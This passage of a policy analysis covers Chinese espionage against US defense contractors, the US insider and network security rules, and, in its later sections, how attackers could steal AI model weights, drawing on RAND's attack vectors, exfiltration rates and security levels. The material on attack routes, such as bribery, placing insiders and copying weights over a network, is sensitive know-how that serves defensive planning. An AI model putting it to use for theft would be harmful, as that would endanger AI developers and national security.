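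The dip in CSIS's list reversed within a year, and it also partly reflects when people discovered and reported intrusions. Both sources are good evidence that known Chinese hacking fell, but weaker evidence of how much the hacking itself changed.

For weapons designs, the larger problem is that the agreement covered theft for economic advantage. It did not clearly forbid military espionage, which would include the Chinese air force stealing radar data to build a better fighter. According to Segal, Admiral Michael Rogers, then director of the NSA, told a House committee in March 2016 that Chinese hackers were still exploiting the networks of the American defense industry. The theft of 614 gigabytes from a Navy contractor came less than two years later.

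Critics have called the strategy of indicting Chinese hackers a failure. Goldsmith and Williams (2018) did so in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*. After prosecutors charged four more Chinese officers over the theft of personal data from the credit bureau Equifax, Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers* said the strategy looked like a "spectacular failure" as deterrence. This seems fair if the aim was to stop Chinese hacking. But charges can also help companies recognize the hackers' tools, let police seize their domains, and make foreign travel risky for the people named. Hinck and Maurer think such disruption can be worthwhile even if nobody is deterred.

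Prison has not obviously deterred insiders either. Judge Carney said he wanted to use Chung's sentence to tell China to "stop sending your spies here", but in November 2026 an active-duty Army sergeant admitted conspiring to pass classified information to recipients connected to China (Miller, 2026, *Active-duty Army sergeant pleads guilty in China-linked intelligence case*). Such cases don't show how many engineers decided not to steal after reading about Mak or Chung. A prison sentence does at least end an insider's access, whereas an indicted officer in Shanghai can keep working.

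### When prosecutors accuse the wrong person

Suspected insiders live within reach of American courts, so people whom investigators wrongly suspect can be arrested and charged. Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service in Ohio, was arrested in October 2014. Prosecutors accused her of illegally taking information from a restricted government database on dams and of lying to investigators. They dropped the charges in March 2015, shortly before her trial.

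A Chinese hacking campaign targeted the database in 2013, according to CSIS, so the government had reason to worry about it, but the hacking was not evidence against Chen. The Commerce Department still fired her in 2016. An administrative judge later called her the victim of a gross injustice, and in 2022 the department agreed to a settlement worth about $1.8 million.

In May 2015, armed FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, at his home. Prosecutors said he had sent colleagues in China the design of a pocket heater, a device for making thin superconducting films, which he had promised to keep confidential. Experts, including one of the device's inventors, explained that the diagrams in his emails showed something else. Prosecutors dropped the case that September, and Xi sued the government.

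Officials had mistaken Xi's ordinary scientific exchange for theft. He was cleared before trial, but by then he had been arrested in front of his family and publicly accused of helping China. Mak's jury had to decide a related question, whether his conference papers were already public, but in his case the prosecution's technical evidence held up at trial.

If prosecutors wrongly name an officer in Shanghai as a hacker, he stays free as long as he avoids traveling, but he cannot contest the charge without risking arrest. Xu Zewei can now argue mistaken identity in court, but only after months in custody.

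In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative to focus prosecutors on Chinese economic espionage and related crimes. In some of its best-known cases, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese funding or positions rather than stealing technology. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022.

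Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's national security division, ended the initiative a month later. He said he had found no sign that bias influenced any prosecution, and that genuine national security concerns had driven the work. But he accepted that grouping cases under China's name had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China more harshly. He replaced the initiative with a broader strategy against hostile states and promised to keep prosecuting Chinese espionage. The department also had some strong cases in those years, including the one that ended in Xu Yanjun's conviction in November 2021.

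CSIS says nationality helps predict espionage but ethnicity does not, because Beijing can more easily recruit or coerce Chinese citizens who come to the United States to work or study than Americans of Chinese descent. This explanation is sensible, although Mak and Chung were both naturalized Americans. CSIS's list of cases cannot establish the claim, because it doesn't include how many people in each group did not spy.

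Even if nationality helps predict espionage, it is very weak evidence about any one person. CSIS classed 41 percent of the people involved as private Chinese citizens, which would be about 92 of its 224 incidents. American universities enrolled roughly 290,000 Chinese students in the 2021–22 academic year. If all 92 incidents had involved different students from that year, they would amount to about one student in 3,200. The known share is much smaller, because some of the incidents involved hackers who may never have visited the United States, and the incidents cover more than two decades. Unknown cases would raise the share, but they would have to outnumber the known ones many times over before Chinese nationality became useful evidence against someone.

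The cases against Chen and Xiaoxing Xi both began before the China Initiative, so ending it could not by itself prevent similar mistakes. Showing the diagrams to one of the pocket heater's inventors before Xi's arrest might have been enough to prevent the mistake in his case.

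## How did US policy divide the work between insiders and networks?

Prosecutors usually act after a theft. To prevent thefts, the US government has two sets of security rules for defense contractors. One covers insiders and applies to companies and people with access to classified information, while the other covers contractors' networks and mostly protects unclassified information. An engineer like Mak is an insider, but the unclassified papers he took fall mainly under the network rules.

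### Insider rules after WikiLeaks

The current insider rules grew out of a leak to the public, not a theft of weapons designs. In 2010 WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents, released a huge collection of classified American files that an Army intelligence analyst had copied. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, the government formed a committee to review how it handled classified information. President Obama signed the resulting order on October 7, 2011. Courts had convicted Mak and Chung by then, but their cases concerned export-controlled data and trade secrets.

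Executive Order 13587, published in the Federal Register as *Structural Reforms To Improve the Security of Classified Networks* (2011), covers agencies that operate or access classified computer networks and everyone who uses those networks, including contractors. Each agency must appoint a senior official, run an insider threat program and report every year on its own compliance. The order sets no penalty for an agency that falls short.

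The order also divided the work inside the government. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence lead a task force on insider threats, which draws its staff from the FBI and the government's counterintelligence office. The Secretary of Defense and the director of the NSA develop the technical standards for protecting classified information on networks. The two groups work separately but answer to one steering committee, where they can settle disputes.

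The task force had a year to issue minimum standards for agencies, and the White House published them in November 2012, a few weeks late. The standards require agencies to train employees, combine information from their security and personnel offices, and monitor what people do on classified networks. CNSSD 504, a related directive listed in NITTF's *Policy & Legal*, requires agencies to be able to record keystrokes and capture users' screens.

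The requirement for contractors came later. DCSA's *Information on Pending Insider-Threat Program Requirements for Industry* gave them notice of the coming rules, but the Pentagon did not add the requirement to its industrial security manual until May 2016. Cleared contractors had until November 30 of that year, more than five years after Obama's order, to set up programs. The requirement has been part of a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, since 2021.

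That regulation requires a cleared contractor to gather and report signs that a cleared employee may be a threat, train its cleared staff, and monitor users of its classified systems. As Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Unclassified Defense Contractors* explains, the regulation applies to companies that need access to classified information. A company that does only unclassified work therefore has no duty under it to run an insider threat program, even if its designs are valuable.

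### Network rules after the contractor intrusions

The Pentagon's first response to hacking at contractors was a voluntary program. Around 2007, after intrusions at several companies, including some working on the F-35, it began a pilot to share information about hackers with a small group of large contractors. The Wall Street Journal did not report the F-35 thefts until April 2009.

A member company reports an intrusion to the Pentagon's cyber crime center. Analysts there study the malware and send the other members the means to recognize it. This works well only if hackers reuse their tools, which they didn't do in the BRICKSTORM campaign. The Pentagon opened the program to all eligible cleared contractors in 2012, and in 2024 to uncleared companies that hold sensitive defense data. A company faces no penalty for staying out, and a small supplier with one computer administrator might struggle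 to use the warnings even if it joined.

In November 2013, five months after Frank Kendall told senators he was not confident about the F-35's unclassified data, the Pentagon introduced compulsory rules through a new contract clause. The clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, is part of the Pentagon's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. It now requires contractors to protect "covered defense information", which is mostly controlled unclassified information that they receive or create for a defense contract. They must follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

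The clause also requires a company to report a hack to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it and to preserve images of the affected computers for 90 days. The company must impose the same duties on subcontractors that hold the data. In principle, this addresses the problem of Lockheed sending drawings to suppliers with weaker networks.

Contractors mostly judged their own cybersecurity compliance for years, until the Pentagon introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check it. A 2021 revision cut the program from five levels to three, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. Level 1 covers basic, nonpublic information about a contract, and Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information such as technical drawings, according to National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*. Level 3 adds requirements for the most sensitive programs,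 and government staff assess the contractors.

| Rule | Who must comply | Information covered | Main duties | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13587 and the 2012 standards | Agencies that use classified networks | Classified | Run an insider threat program; monitor users | The agency, the task force, and the Pentagon with the NSA | None in the order |
| 2016 change, now 32 CFR Part 117 | Cleared contractors | Classified | Report and train; monitor users of classified systems | DCSA | Possible loss of the facility clearance |
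| Information-sharing program | Volunteers | Threat information about networks holding defense data | Exchange warnings about hackers | No compliance checks | None |
| DFARS 252.204-7012 and NIST SP 800-171 | Contractors and subcontractors with covered defense information | Mostly controlled unclassified information | Meet 110 requirements; report hacks within 72 hours | Mainly the company, with some government assessments | Contract penalties; False Claims Act suits |
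| CMMC | Companies seeking contracts that include it | Contract information and controlled unclassified information | Show compliance at the required level | The company, an outside assessor or the government | Ineligibility for the contract; False Claims Act suits |

### Would these rules have covered the stolen data?

None of these rules existed when Mak and Chung were stealing or when Su Bin's partner entered Boeing's network, but applying them to those cases shows how much each set covers.

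Mak had a secret clearance, so today his employer's insider threat program would cover him. Its staff could act on warning signs such as unreported foreign contacts. But the papers on his disk were unclassified, and the company would not have to monitor what he did with them on an unclassified computer. The DFARS clause would probably cover the papers, since they contained export-controlled data from Navy work. It would not cover them if the jury had found that they were already public.

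A clause for defense contracts would not cover Chung's shuttle specifications, which belonged to a NASA program, although NASA has its own security rules. It would probably cover the B-1 manuals, even in a binder, because they concerned an Air Force bomber and the NIST requirements apply to paper as well as disks. The insider rules would have covered Chung only until his clearance ended in 2002, so they would not have applied to his downloads the following year.

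The DFARS clause would clearly cover the C-17 manual that the State Department confirmed as export-controlled, but not a brochure. If the clause had applied to Boeing in 2010, the company would have had to report the intrusion within 72 hours of discovering it, but the hacker could have been in the network for months or years by then.

The network rules would therefore cover much of the data in all three cases, while the insider rules would cover Mak and, for part of his career, Chung. This is odd because insiders committed two of the three thefts. The DFARS clause would have required Power Paragon to protect Mak's papers against outsiders, but Mak had written them and could open them without anyone else's password.

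### What employers must watch on unclassified systems

The NIST requirements include some protection against insiders. A company must limit each user to the access their job requires and keep logs that trace actions to individuals. It must also screen employees before letting them use systems with controlled unclassified information, control removable drives, and train staff to recognize signs of an insider threat.

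The company must also review its logs for suspicious or unusual activity. However, the NIST list doesn't define what is unusual for an engineer with valid access, and it doesn't require companies to record keystrokes and screens, which agencies must be able to do on classified networks. A company can meet the requirements with software that looks for malware and failed logins, neither of which would reveal an employee reading drawings he is allowed to read.

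Chung's downloads before his September 2002 trip to China show why theft is hard to detect from computer logs alone. A log would have recorded that he took more than 500 specifications, but an engineer on a busy project might do the same. The downloads looked suspicious only to someone who also knew about the trip and the coming layoff, and a company's computer staff may know about neither. Chenguang Gong's transfers would have been easier to stop, because a company can block unapproved drives without knowing why an engineer is using one.

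Companies can choose to monitor unclassified systems more closely, and large contractors have good reasons to do so. Small manufacturers have fewer people to review the alerts, and those that do only unclassified work are not required to employ an insider threat official.

The Pentagon has proposed extending a different security check to unclassified work. Under a draft rule of May 2026, DCSA would examine the foreign ownership of companies with defense contracts worth more than $5 million, even if they have never needed a clearance. The rule would generally exempt commercial products and services. It would help if a foreign state bought a supplier, but not against an employee like Chung, who worked for an American company.

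### What auditors found

Audits suggest that many contractors have not met the basic network requirements. In July 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general reported deficiencies at all nine contractors whose networks it assessed. Some had weak passwords or did not require a second proof of identity at login, and some had left known flaws unfixed. The auditors did not pick the nine at random, so the result does not show how common such deficiencies are across the industry.

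A 2022 audit of ten universities and research companies found similar weaknesses at several of them. In December 2023 the inspector general reviewed five audits since 2018 and found the same problems recurring. Several of these problems help both insiders and hackers. Uncontrolled removable drives make it easier for an engineer to copy files, and giving people more access than they need also exposes more to a hacker who steals their passwords.

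The evidence on insider programs mostly concerns government offices. In 2015 GAO examined six parts of the Defense Department and found that all had begun to apply the minimum standards. Only three had established a baseline of normal user activity, without which abnormal activity is hard to recognize. DCSA's reviews are the main check on contractors, and GAO found in a 2026 audit that they were much less frequent than planned. A contractor could therefore run a poor insider program for two or three years before DCSA reviewed it.

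The government also enforces the network rules through the False Claims Act, which lets it recover up to three times its losses from companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment. On November 3, 2026, the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The companies allegedly claimed payment between 2018 and 2024 knowing that they did not meet their contracts' security requirements. They allegedly had no proper security plans for much of that time and, from February 2023, stored engineering documents with a cloud provider whose security they had not confirmed.

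The government did not identify any hack or loss of data in that case, and a settlement does not establish that the allegations were true. But the sum is large enough to worry other contractors. The threat of a similar case mainly encourages them to report their network security accurately, because that is what they have to certify. It gives them much less reason to look for dishonest engineers on unclassified projects.

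### CMMC's second phase did not begin

CMMC was supposed to make self-assessment less important. Its first phase, which began on November 10, 2025, let contractors assess themselves at Levels 1 and 2. The second phase, due to start on November 10, 2026, would have required many companies with controlled unclassified information to use an outside assessor.

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase, blaming high costs and paperwork that it said were driving innovative companies out of defense work. Under a September 3 memo, contracting officers were to remove requirements for outside assessments, and the phase was still on hold on November 18, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. Contractors must still meet the NIST requirements and assess themselves, and the government still does some assessments.

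A task force had 60 days to review the program. By late October it had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). More than half of the 1,100-plus responses to the Pentagon's request for comments supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). This is unsurprising, since contractors would have to pay for the assessments.

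Complaints about cost deserve serious attention. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company called SmartCert, told a House subcommittee that he had received a quote of just under $200,000, or almost $40,000 per employee, to prepare for and pass a Level 2 assessment. He wanted the Pentagon to mark controlled information more precisely so that fewer companies would need the assessment, but he did not want weaker security.

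Better marking won't solve the problem for every supplier. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a machining company in Georgia, told the same hearing that her subcontractors need technical details to do work such as heat treatment. Engineers cannot black out the sensitive parts of a drawing if the subcontractor needs them. Lattie suggested secure online workspaces where suppliers could use the data without storing it themselves. A hacker who broke into a supplier's server would then find less, though Giddens noted that machine shops would still need some printed drawings.

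The pause removed the independent check just as it was about to become common, and the inspector general's audits suggest that companies needed one. In a Redspin survey, most respondents already had a Level 2 certification or were still working toward one despite the pause, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin sells CMMC assessments, so its respondents may be more interested in certification than most contractors.

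### How much money and staff went to each?

Published budget totals don't separate spending on insider threats from spending on network security, so they can't be used to measure how the government divided its effort. The Defense Department requested $15.1 billion for cyberspace activities in fiscal 2026, up 4.1 percent, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. That total includes the department's own networks and its offensive operations, so most of it has little to do with contractors' security.

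DCSA had 479 people for industrial security. They review both contractors' classified computer systems and their insider threat programs, so they can't be counted as insider staff. Comparing 479 people with $15.1 billion would therefore be meaningless, though it would make the government look far more interested in hackers. A useful comparison would need the cost of checking contractors' networks and the cost of checking their insider threat programs, both for the same companies.

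### Should one program handle both?

There are good reasons to keep the insider and network programs separate. Interviewing a worried colleague about an engineer's sudden wealth takes different skills from analyzing malware. The investigator may also need personnel files that most of the computer staff should not see. Mistakes in insider investigations also do more harm. Sherry Chen and Xiaoxing Xi were arrested and publicly accused, whereas an internet address blocked by mistake can be restored in minutes.

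Obama's order requires agencies to protect privacy and civil liberties when they carry it out. It also bars their insider programs from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. Programs aimed at foreign hackers rarely have to account for whistleblowers.

But separate programs can miss thefts that involve both an insider and a network intrusion. At the French engine maker's office, Tian Xi allegedly installed the malware, and Gu Gen, the security chief, allegedly warned the hackers. A network team looking only at the malware would have had no reason to suspect Tian and might have asked Gu for help. Conversely, when an intruder uses a stolen password, the activity looks like the employee's until someone asks the employee where he was.

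Companies can get most of the benefit without merging everything. If personnel staff told a small joint team that an engineer had resigned, the team could check whether he had recently copied an unusual number of files. It would not need his medical records or the contents of his email. In January 2026 CISA published guidance on such teams for companies that run critical infrastructure, combining cybersecurity with physical security and staff awareness, according to Inside Privacy's *Insider Threats*. Contractors are not required to follow the guidance.

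### What the 2026 defense act asks of AI suppliers

Congress has begun to apply the contractor rules to artificial intelligence. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for AI systems that the department acquires. The section, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), covers model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), source code, training data and details of the methods used to build the system.

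The department must then change its contract rules so that AI suppliers follow the framework. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must give protection similar to that of national security systems, which include classified networks. The framework should build on CMMC as far as possible, but that looks less practical now that the Pentagon has suspended part of the program.

The section addresses insiders less directly. It mentions insider threats only as part of the risk "posed to and by the workforce of the Department of Defense", which does not include a supplier's engineers. But the framework must also address the theft of AI systems and data, and the section doesn't limit this to theft by hackers. Officials could therefore require suppliers to vet and monitor employees who can copy model weights, though the section doesn't oblige them to. A model that a company keeps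 for its own use and never sells to the department would probably fall outside the section.

Congress also told the department to weigh security against any slowdown in AI development. It required a status report by June 16, 2026, but set no deadline for finishing the framework, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026). The law firm points out that CMMC took years to move from a provision in an earlier defense act into contracts.

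Some members of Congress want rules aimed at insiders at AI companies. In June 2026, Representative Ronny Jackson offered an amendment to the next defense act that would have the Pentagon issue guidance on vetting, access controls and monitoring at AI contractors. Under the text in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), contractors would not have to follow the guidance.

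A stronger Senate bill, introduced on September 29 by Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, would make large AI suppliers report how they vet staff and guard against insider threats, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, writes that suppliers would also have to disclose who has access to model weights and report a theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it. The bill covers theft by insiders and through network intrusion, but its guidance on reducing insider risk would still be voluntary. Suppliers would have to tell the Pentagon how they protect their weights from their own staff, but they would not have to meet any particular standard.

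The bill applies only to companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has. Neither the bill nor the fiscal 2027 defense act had become law by mid-November. The House passed its version of the defense act in July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate had not taken up its own, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, will expire.

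## How does stealing AI model weights compare with stealing aircraft designs?

An AI model's weights differ from a fighter's drawings in ways that matter to a thief. The weights are numbers that form a single digital object, and a partial copy is worth little. A thief with a full copy, suitable hardware and competent engineers can also run the model without the know-how of the people who trained it. These claims are broadly right, but each has exceptions that affect whether hackers or insiders are the greater danger.

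### One file and its copies

An AI company can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers use the model over the internet, whereas Lockheed has to share F-35 data with its suppliers.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, examines how thieves might get at those servers and draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND (2024) points out that most people who work with a model never need to read the weights themselves, so a company can give them access through software that makes copying difficult. Chung's employers could not do this, because a stress analyst has to read the drawings.

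An AI company keeps more than one copy of its model weights. RAND describes five settings in which a company may need to protect them: training, research, internal use, the service offered to the public, and the sites of customers who run the model themselves. The security of a copy at a customer's site depends on that customer, much as the security of an aircraft drawing depends on the supplier that holds it. RAND also lists extra, less secure copies as a separate attack route.

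### What is part of a model worth?

An engineer can learn something from one aircraft drawing without the rest. The five photographed pages on the F-22's missile launcher were of some use by themselves. A model, however, passes data through many layers of calculation to produce its answers, so a thief who lacks some of the layers cannot run it properly.

Early detection is more valuable against the theft of model weights than against the theft of aircraft designs. A company that catches a hacker halfway through copying its aircraft manuals has probably lost the secrets in that half for good, but an AI company that catches a hacker halfway through copying its weights may have lost very little.

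A model can be useful at less than its full size, though. Engineers often compress models by storing each number less precisely, and RAND says that versions with 4 bits per number still perform decently. Many models also use a "mixture of experts", in which only some sections of the network process each word. RAND warns that a fraction of such a model, perhaps a quarter, might provide dangerous capabilities. It doubts that 1 percent would be useful, but says this could change. It therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

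### What a thief needs to run it

The Gillis' argument that stolen weapons designs are hard to use without tacit knowledge applies much less to weights. The only other things RAND lists that a thief would need are the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture. The architecture is the plan of how the weights fit together, and engineers might be able to infer it from the weights themselves.

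Running a model is cheap compared with training it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are pieces of words. (It converts this to about $0.0065 per word, but must mean per thousand words.) A buyer can use stolen weights almost at once, so in this respect they are more like the exploits that Peter Williams sold than the binders under Chung's house.

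The thief still needs hardware to run the stolen model. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte, all of which has to be held in fast memory while the model runs. If each AI chip holds 100 gigabytes, a single copy needs at least ten chips. An intelligence service could easily afford that, but a company that wanted to serve millions of customers would need far more. The thief also needs engineers to set up the software, and they won't learn how to train a better model by running the stolen one.

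A stolen model also loses its value fairly quickly. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) argues that once someone has demonstrated an AI capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware improves and knowledge spreads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods alone halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model two years later takes an eighth of the computing power. An air force may fly the same fighter for decades, so details of its radar could stay useful much longer. Still, a thief could do a lot of harm with a leading model in two years.

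### How long does it take to copy a terabyte?

An ordinary office connection, carrying 100 million bits a second, would move a terabyte in about 22 hours. If the company let only 10 gigabytes a day leave the servers that hold the weights, copying it would take 100 days.

The table gives the times for the full terabyte and for 100 gigabytes, which is the useful size if a company follows RAND's advice to divide by ten.

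| Outbound rate | 1 terabyte | 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 10 days |
| 10 gigabytes a year (1 percent of the full weights) | 100 years | 10 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 29 years |

The size of the data alone has not protected defense companies from theft. The 614 gigabytes stolen from the Navy contractor equal about three-fifths of this model's size, and the F-35 intruders reportedly took several terabytes. If the hackers spread the Navy theft evenly over its two months, they took about 10 gigabytes a day, so a daily limit of 10 gigabytes would hardly have slowed them down.

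A limit of 10 gigabytes a day offers little protection for weights. Copying a terabyte at that rate takes 100 days, which is less than the four months or so that companies typically take to discover spies on their networks. The limit helps only if the copying takes longer than the company needs to notice it.

### Limiting what leaves the servers

RAND suggests much stricter limits. A company could let researchers run their own code on a server that holds the weights but sends out very little data, for example less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year. It could instead restrict staff to approved operations that return the model's answers and not its weights, or let them work freely on computers in a secure room with no outside connections.

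RAND's example figures for the limited server are not quite consistent. It suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher and gives 50 accounts as an example. If everyone used the full quota, 600 gigabytes a year would leave the server, which is 1 percent of the weights only if the model takes up 60 terabytes. For a 1-terabyte model, the company would need smaller quotas or far fewer accounts to stay under 1 percent.

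The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about such limits. Some called them an incredibly useful way to prevent theft that would hardly interfere with legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm that work. One difficulty is the volume of traffic from the public service. If customers receive 100 million answers a day of 2 kilobytes each, the answers total 200 gigabytes a day, so the company could not apply a 10-gigabyte limit to all its traffic. It would have to separate the answers from everything else that leaves the servers.

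Limits also work only for large models. RAND acknowledges that they may become impractical if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities.

### Reducing the number of people with access

A company can also give fewer people access to the weights. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1 percent chance of stealing them in a given year, independent of the others. If 1,000 people have access, the probability of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. With 50 people, it is about 5 percent.

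These chances are invented, and a foreign intelligence service could concentrate on the 50 people who remained. But each of them would have to become 20 times as likely to steal before the company's risk of insider theft returned to its original level. A smaller group also gives hackers fewer accounts to take over.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company cannot secure its weights unless it drastically cuts the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others considered this unnecessary or unfeasible. The experts may disagree partly because they mean different things by "access." A company can let more researchers work with a model if they can use it only through an interface that makes the weights hard to copy. But RAND notes that many existing research tools, including popular software for studying how models work, require full access to the weights.

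### How RAND's experts rated the attackers

RAND identified 38 attack vectors, or ways for a thief to get closer to the weights, and grouped attackers into five classes. It then scored how likely an attacker in each class would be to succeed with each vector, from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent), in steps of 20 percentage points.

The last two columns of the table are simple averages of RAND's scores. The network column covers RAND's eight vectors for running unauthorized code and for stealing or misusing credentials. The human column covers its five vectors for human intelligence, including bribery, extortion and getting a candidate hired.

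| Attacker class | Scale of the operation | Network vectors | Human vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One amateur, several days, $1,000 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| OC2 | One professional, several weeks, $10,000 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | 4.9 | 5.0 |

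The network vectors score higher for every class of attacker except the strongest. The human vectors also depend more on the attacker's resources. Bribery scores 1 for a lone professional and 4 for a criminal syndicate. Getting a candidate hired scores 1 for the syndicate, 3 for a standard operation by a major intelligence service, and 5 for a top-priority one.

RAND counts an attack as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, so these scores are not the chance of stealing them. RAND also assumes that the victim is an average technology company with basic security. Averages can mislead because a thief needs only one route that works. RAND's experts agreed less about human vectors than about ordinary hacking, and less about strong attackers than about weak ones, so the figures for recruitment by a major state are among the least certain.

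The comparison also leaves out insiders who volunteer, as Chung did, rather than being bribed or placed. RAND treats such an insider as a type of attacker, not an attack vector, and puts him in the same class as criminal hackers because the two take a similar level of investment to defend against. Each score represents the most capable attacker in a class, so the high network scores for this class may partly reflect what an insider could do.

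### From SL1 to SL5

RAND matched the five classes of attackers with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and listed the minimum measures for each. At SL2, a company keeps the weights only on servers, encrypts them and tracks copies. This level is meant to stop most professional hackers who put in a moderate effort. It does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

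Measures against insiders become central at SL3. The company must make staff use copy-resistant interfaces, require more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and run an insider threat program. It must also meet NIST SP 800-171, the network requirements that many defense contractors have struggled to meet. The insider measures also work against a hacker with an employee's password, so SL3 covers insider theft and network intrusion with one set of rules, while the Pentagon has separate programs for them.

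SL4 adds output limits that hardware enforces, so a hacker who takes over the software cannot simply switch them off. It also includes occasional tests of employees' integrity. At SL5, the company keeps weights that are not in public use on a completely isolated network and supervises everyone who has access. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet possible and expected companies to need help from the national security agencies to reach it. Its experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states.

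In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* proposed a more detailed standard for SL3, with 262 security controls against 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from NIST SP 800-53, a larger catalog of security measures, and designed them for a company to introduce in stages within six to 12 months. In the 2024 scores, 29 vectors gave an OC3 attacker more than a 20 percent chance of success, so RAND must have since changed either its list of vectors or its test of feasibility.

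SL3 is meant to stop insiders and organized crime. It should make theft much harder for an engineer like Chenguang Gong, who copied files to his own drives. But the Chinese intelligence branch that recruited Tian Xi and Gu Gen could probably mount OC4 operations, which SL3 is not meant to stop.

### Does the size of the weights favor hackers?

One argument for worrying more about network intrusion is that even an employee may have to send model weights over a network to steal them. A terabyte of data is too much to memorize, the servers are often far from the office, and a company can block portable drives.

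This is a good argument for watching the network, but it does not show that the thief will be a hacker. An employee who uploads the weights with access the company gave him has committed insider theft, even though the data left over the network. The size of the file makes theft harder for both insiders and hackers. It favors hackers only if they can avoid the limits and alarms better than an employee who may know where these are, which seems unlikely in most companies.

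A stronger argument is that a hacker in another country can try again after a failure, usually without risking arrest, whereas a failed attempt at recruitment may warn the company and expose the recruiter. If each operation has a 5 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an intelligence service that makes 20 attempts has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts are rarely independent, since a good defense tends to stop many of them for the same reason, but being able to try repeatedly is still an advantage.

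AI is probably reducing the labor each attempt takes. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that models' ability to carry out cyber tasks on their own was growing faster than the earlier trend (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). If AI lets one professional do the work of ten, an OC2 attacker becomes more like an OC3 attacker, and the average score for the network vectors rises from 2.6 to 3.8.

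Defenders can use the same models to find and fix software flaws, so it isn't clear who gains more in the long run. Companies that are slow to install fixes will probably lose out. Easier hacking also doesn't make the weights any smaller. It makes intrusion a greater concern mainly at companies that keep their weights on systems hackers can reach from the internet and don't strictly limit what leaves those systems.

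### When are insiders the greater danger?

Isolating a network stops hackers much better than it stops insiders. For an OC4 attacker, RAND gives digital access to an isolated network a score of 2, or a 20 to 40 percent chance. Bribery gets a 4, or 60 to 80 percent. A state that cannot get in over the network may therefore find it easier to bribe an insider.

The gap between those scores would probably be smaller for a well-protected company. RAND scores attacks on the isolated network assuming that network is already in place, but it scores bribery against a company with only basic security. A company careful enough to isolate its weights would probably also monitor its staff. And a bribed employee is of limited use if he can only ask the model questions.

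The argument is strongest for people who can read the full weights or who manage the systems that protect them. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy the company makes, such as one for a new data center. A thief would then have to recruit or deceive several people. Some researchers will still need fuller access than others, and making exceptions for them weakens the protection.

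Insiders' share of the risk should also grow as companies improve their network security, but only if the improvements stop a larger proportion of hackers than of insiders. If a company has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights to hackers in a given year and a 2 percent chance of losing them to an insider, insiders account for about 17 percent of the combined risk. If better security cuts the risk from hackers to 1 percent and leaves the risk from insiders unchanged, insiders' share rises to about 67 percent.

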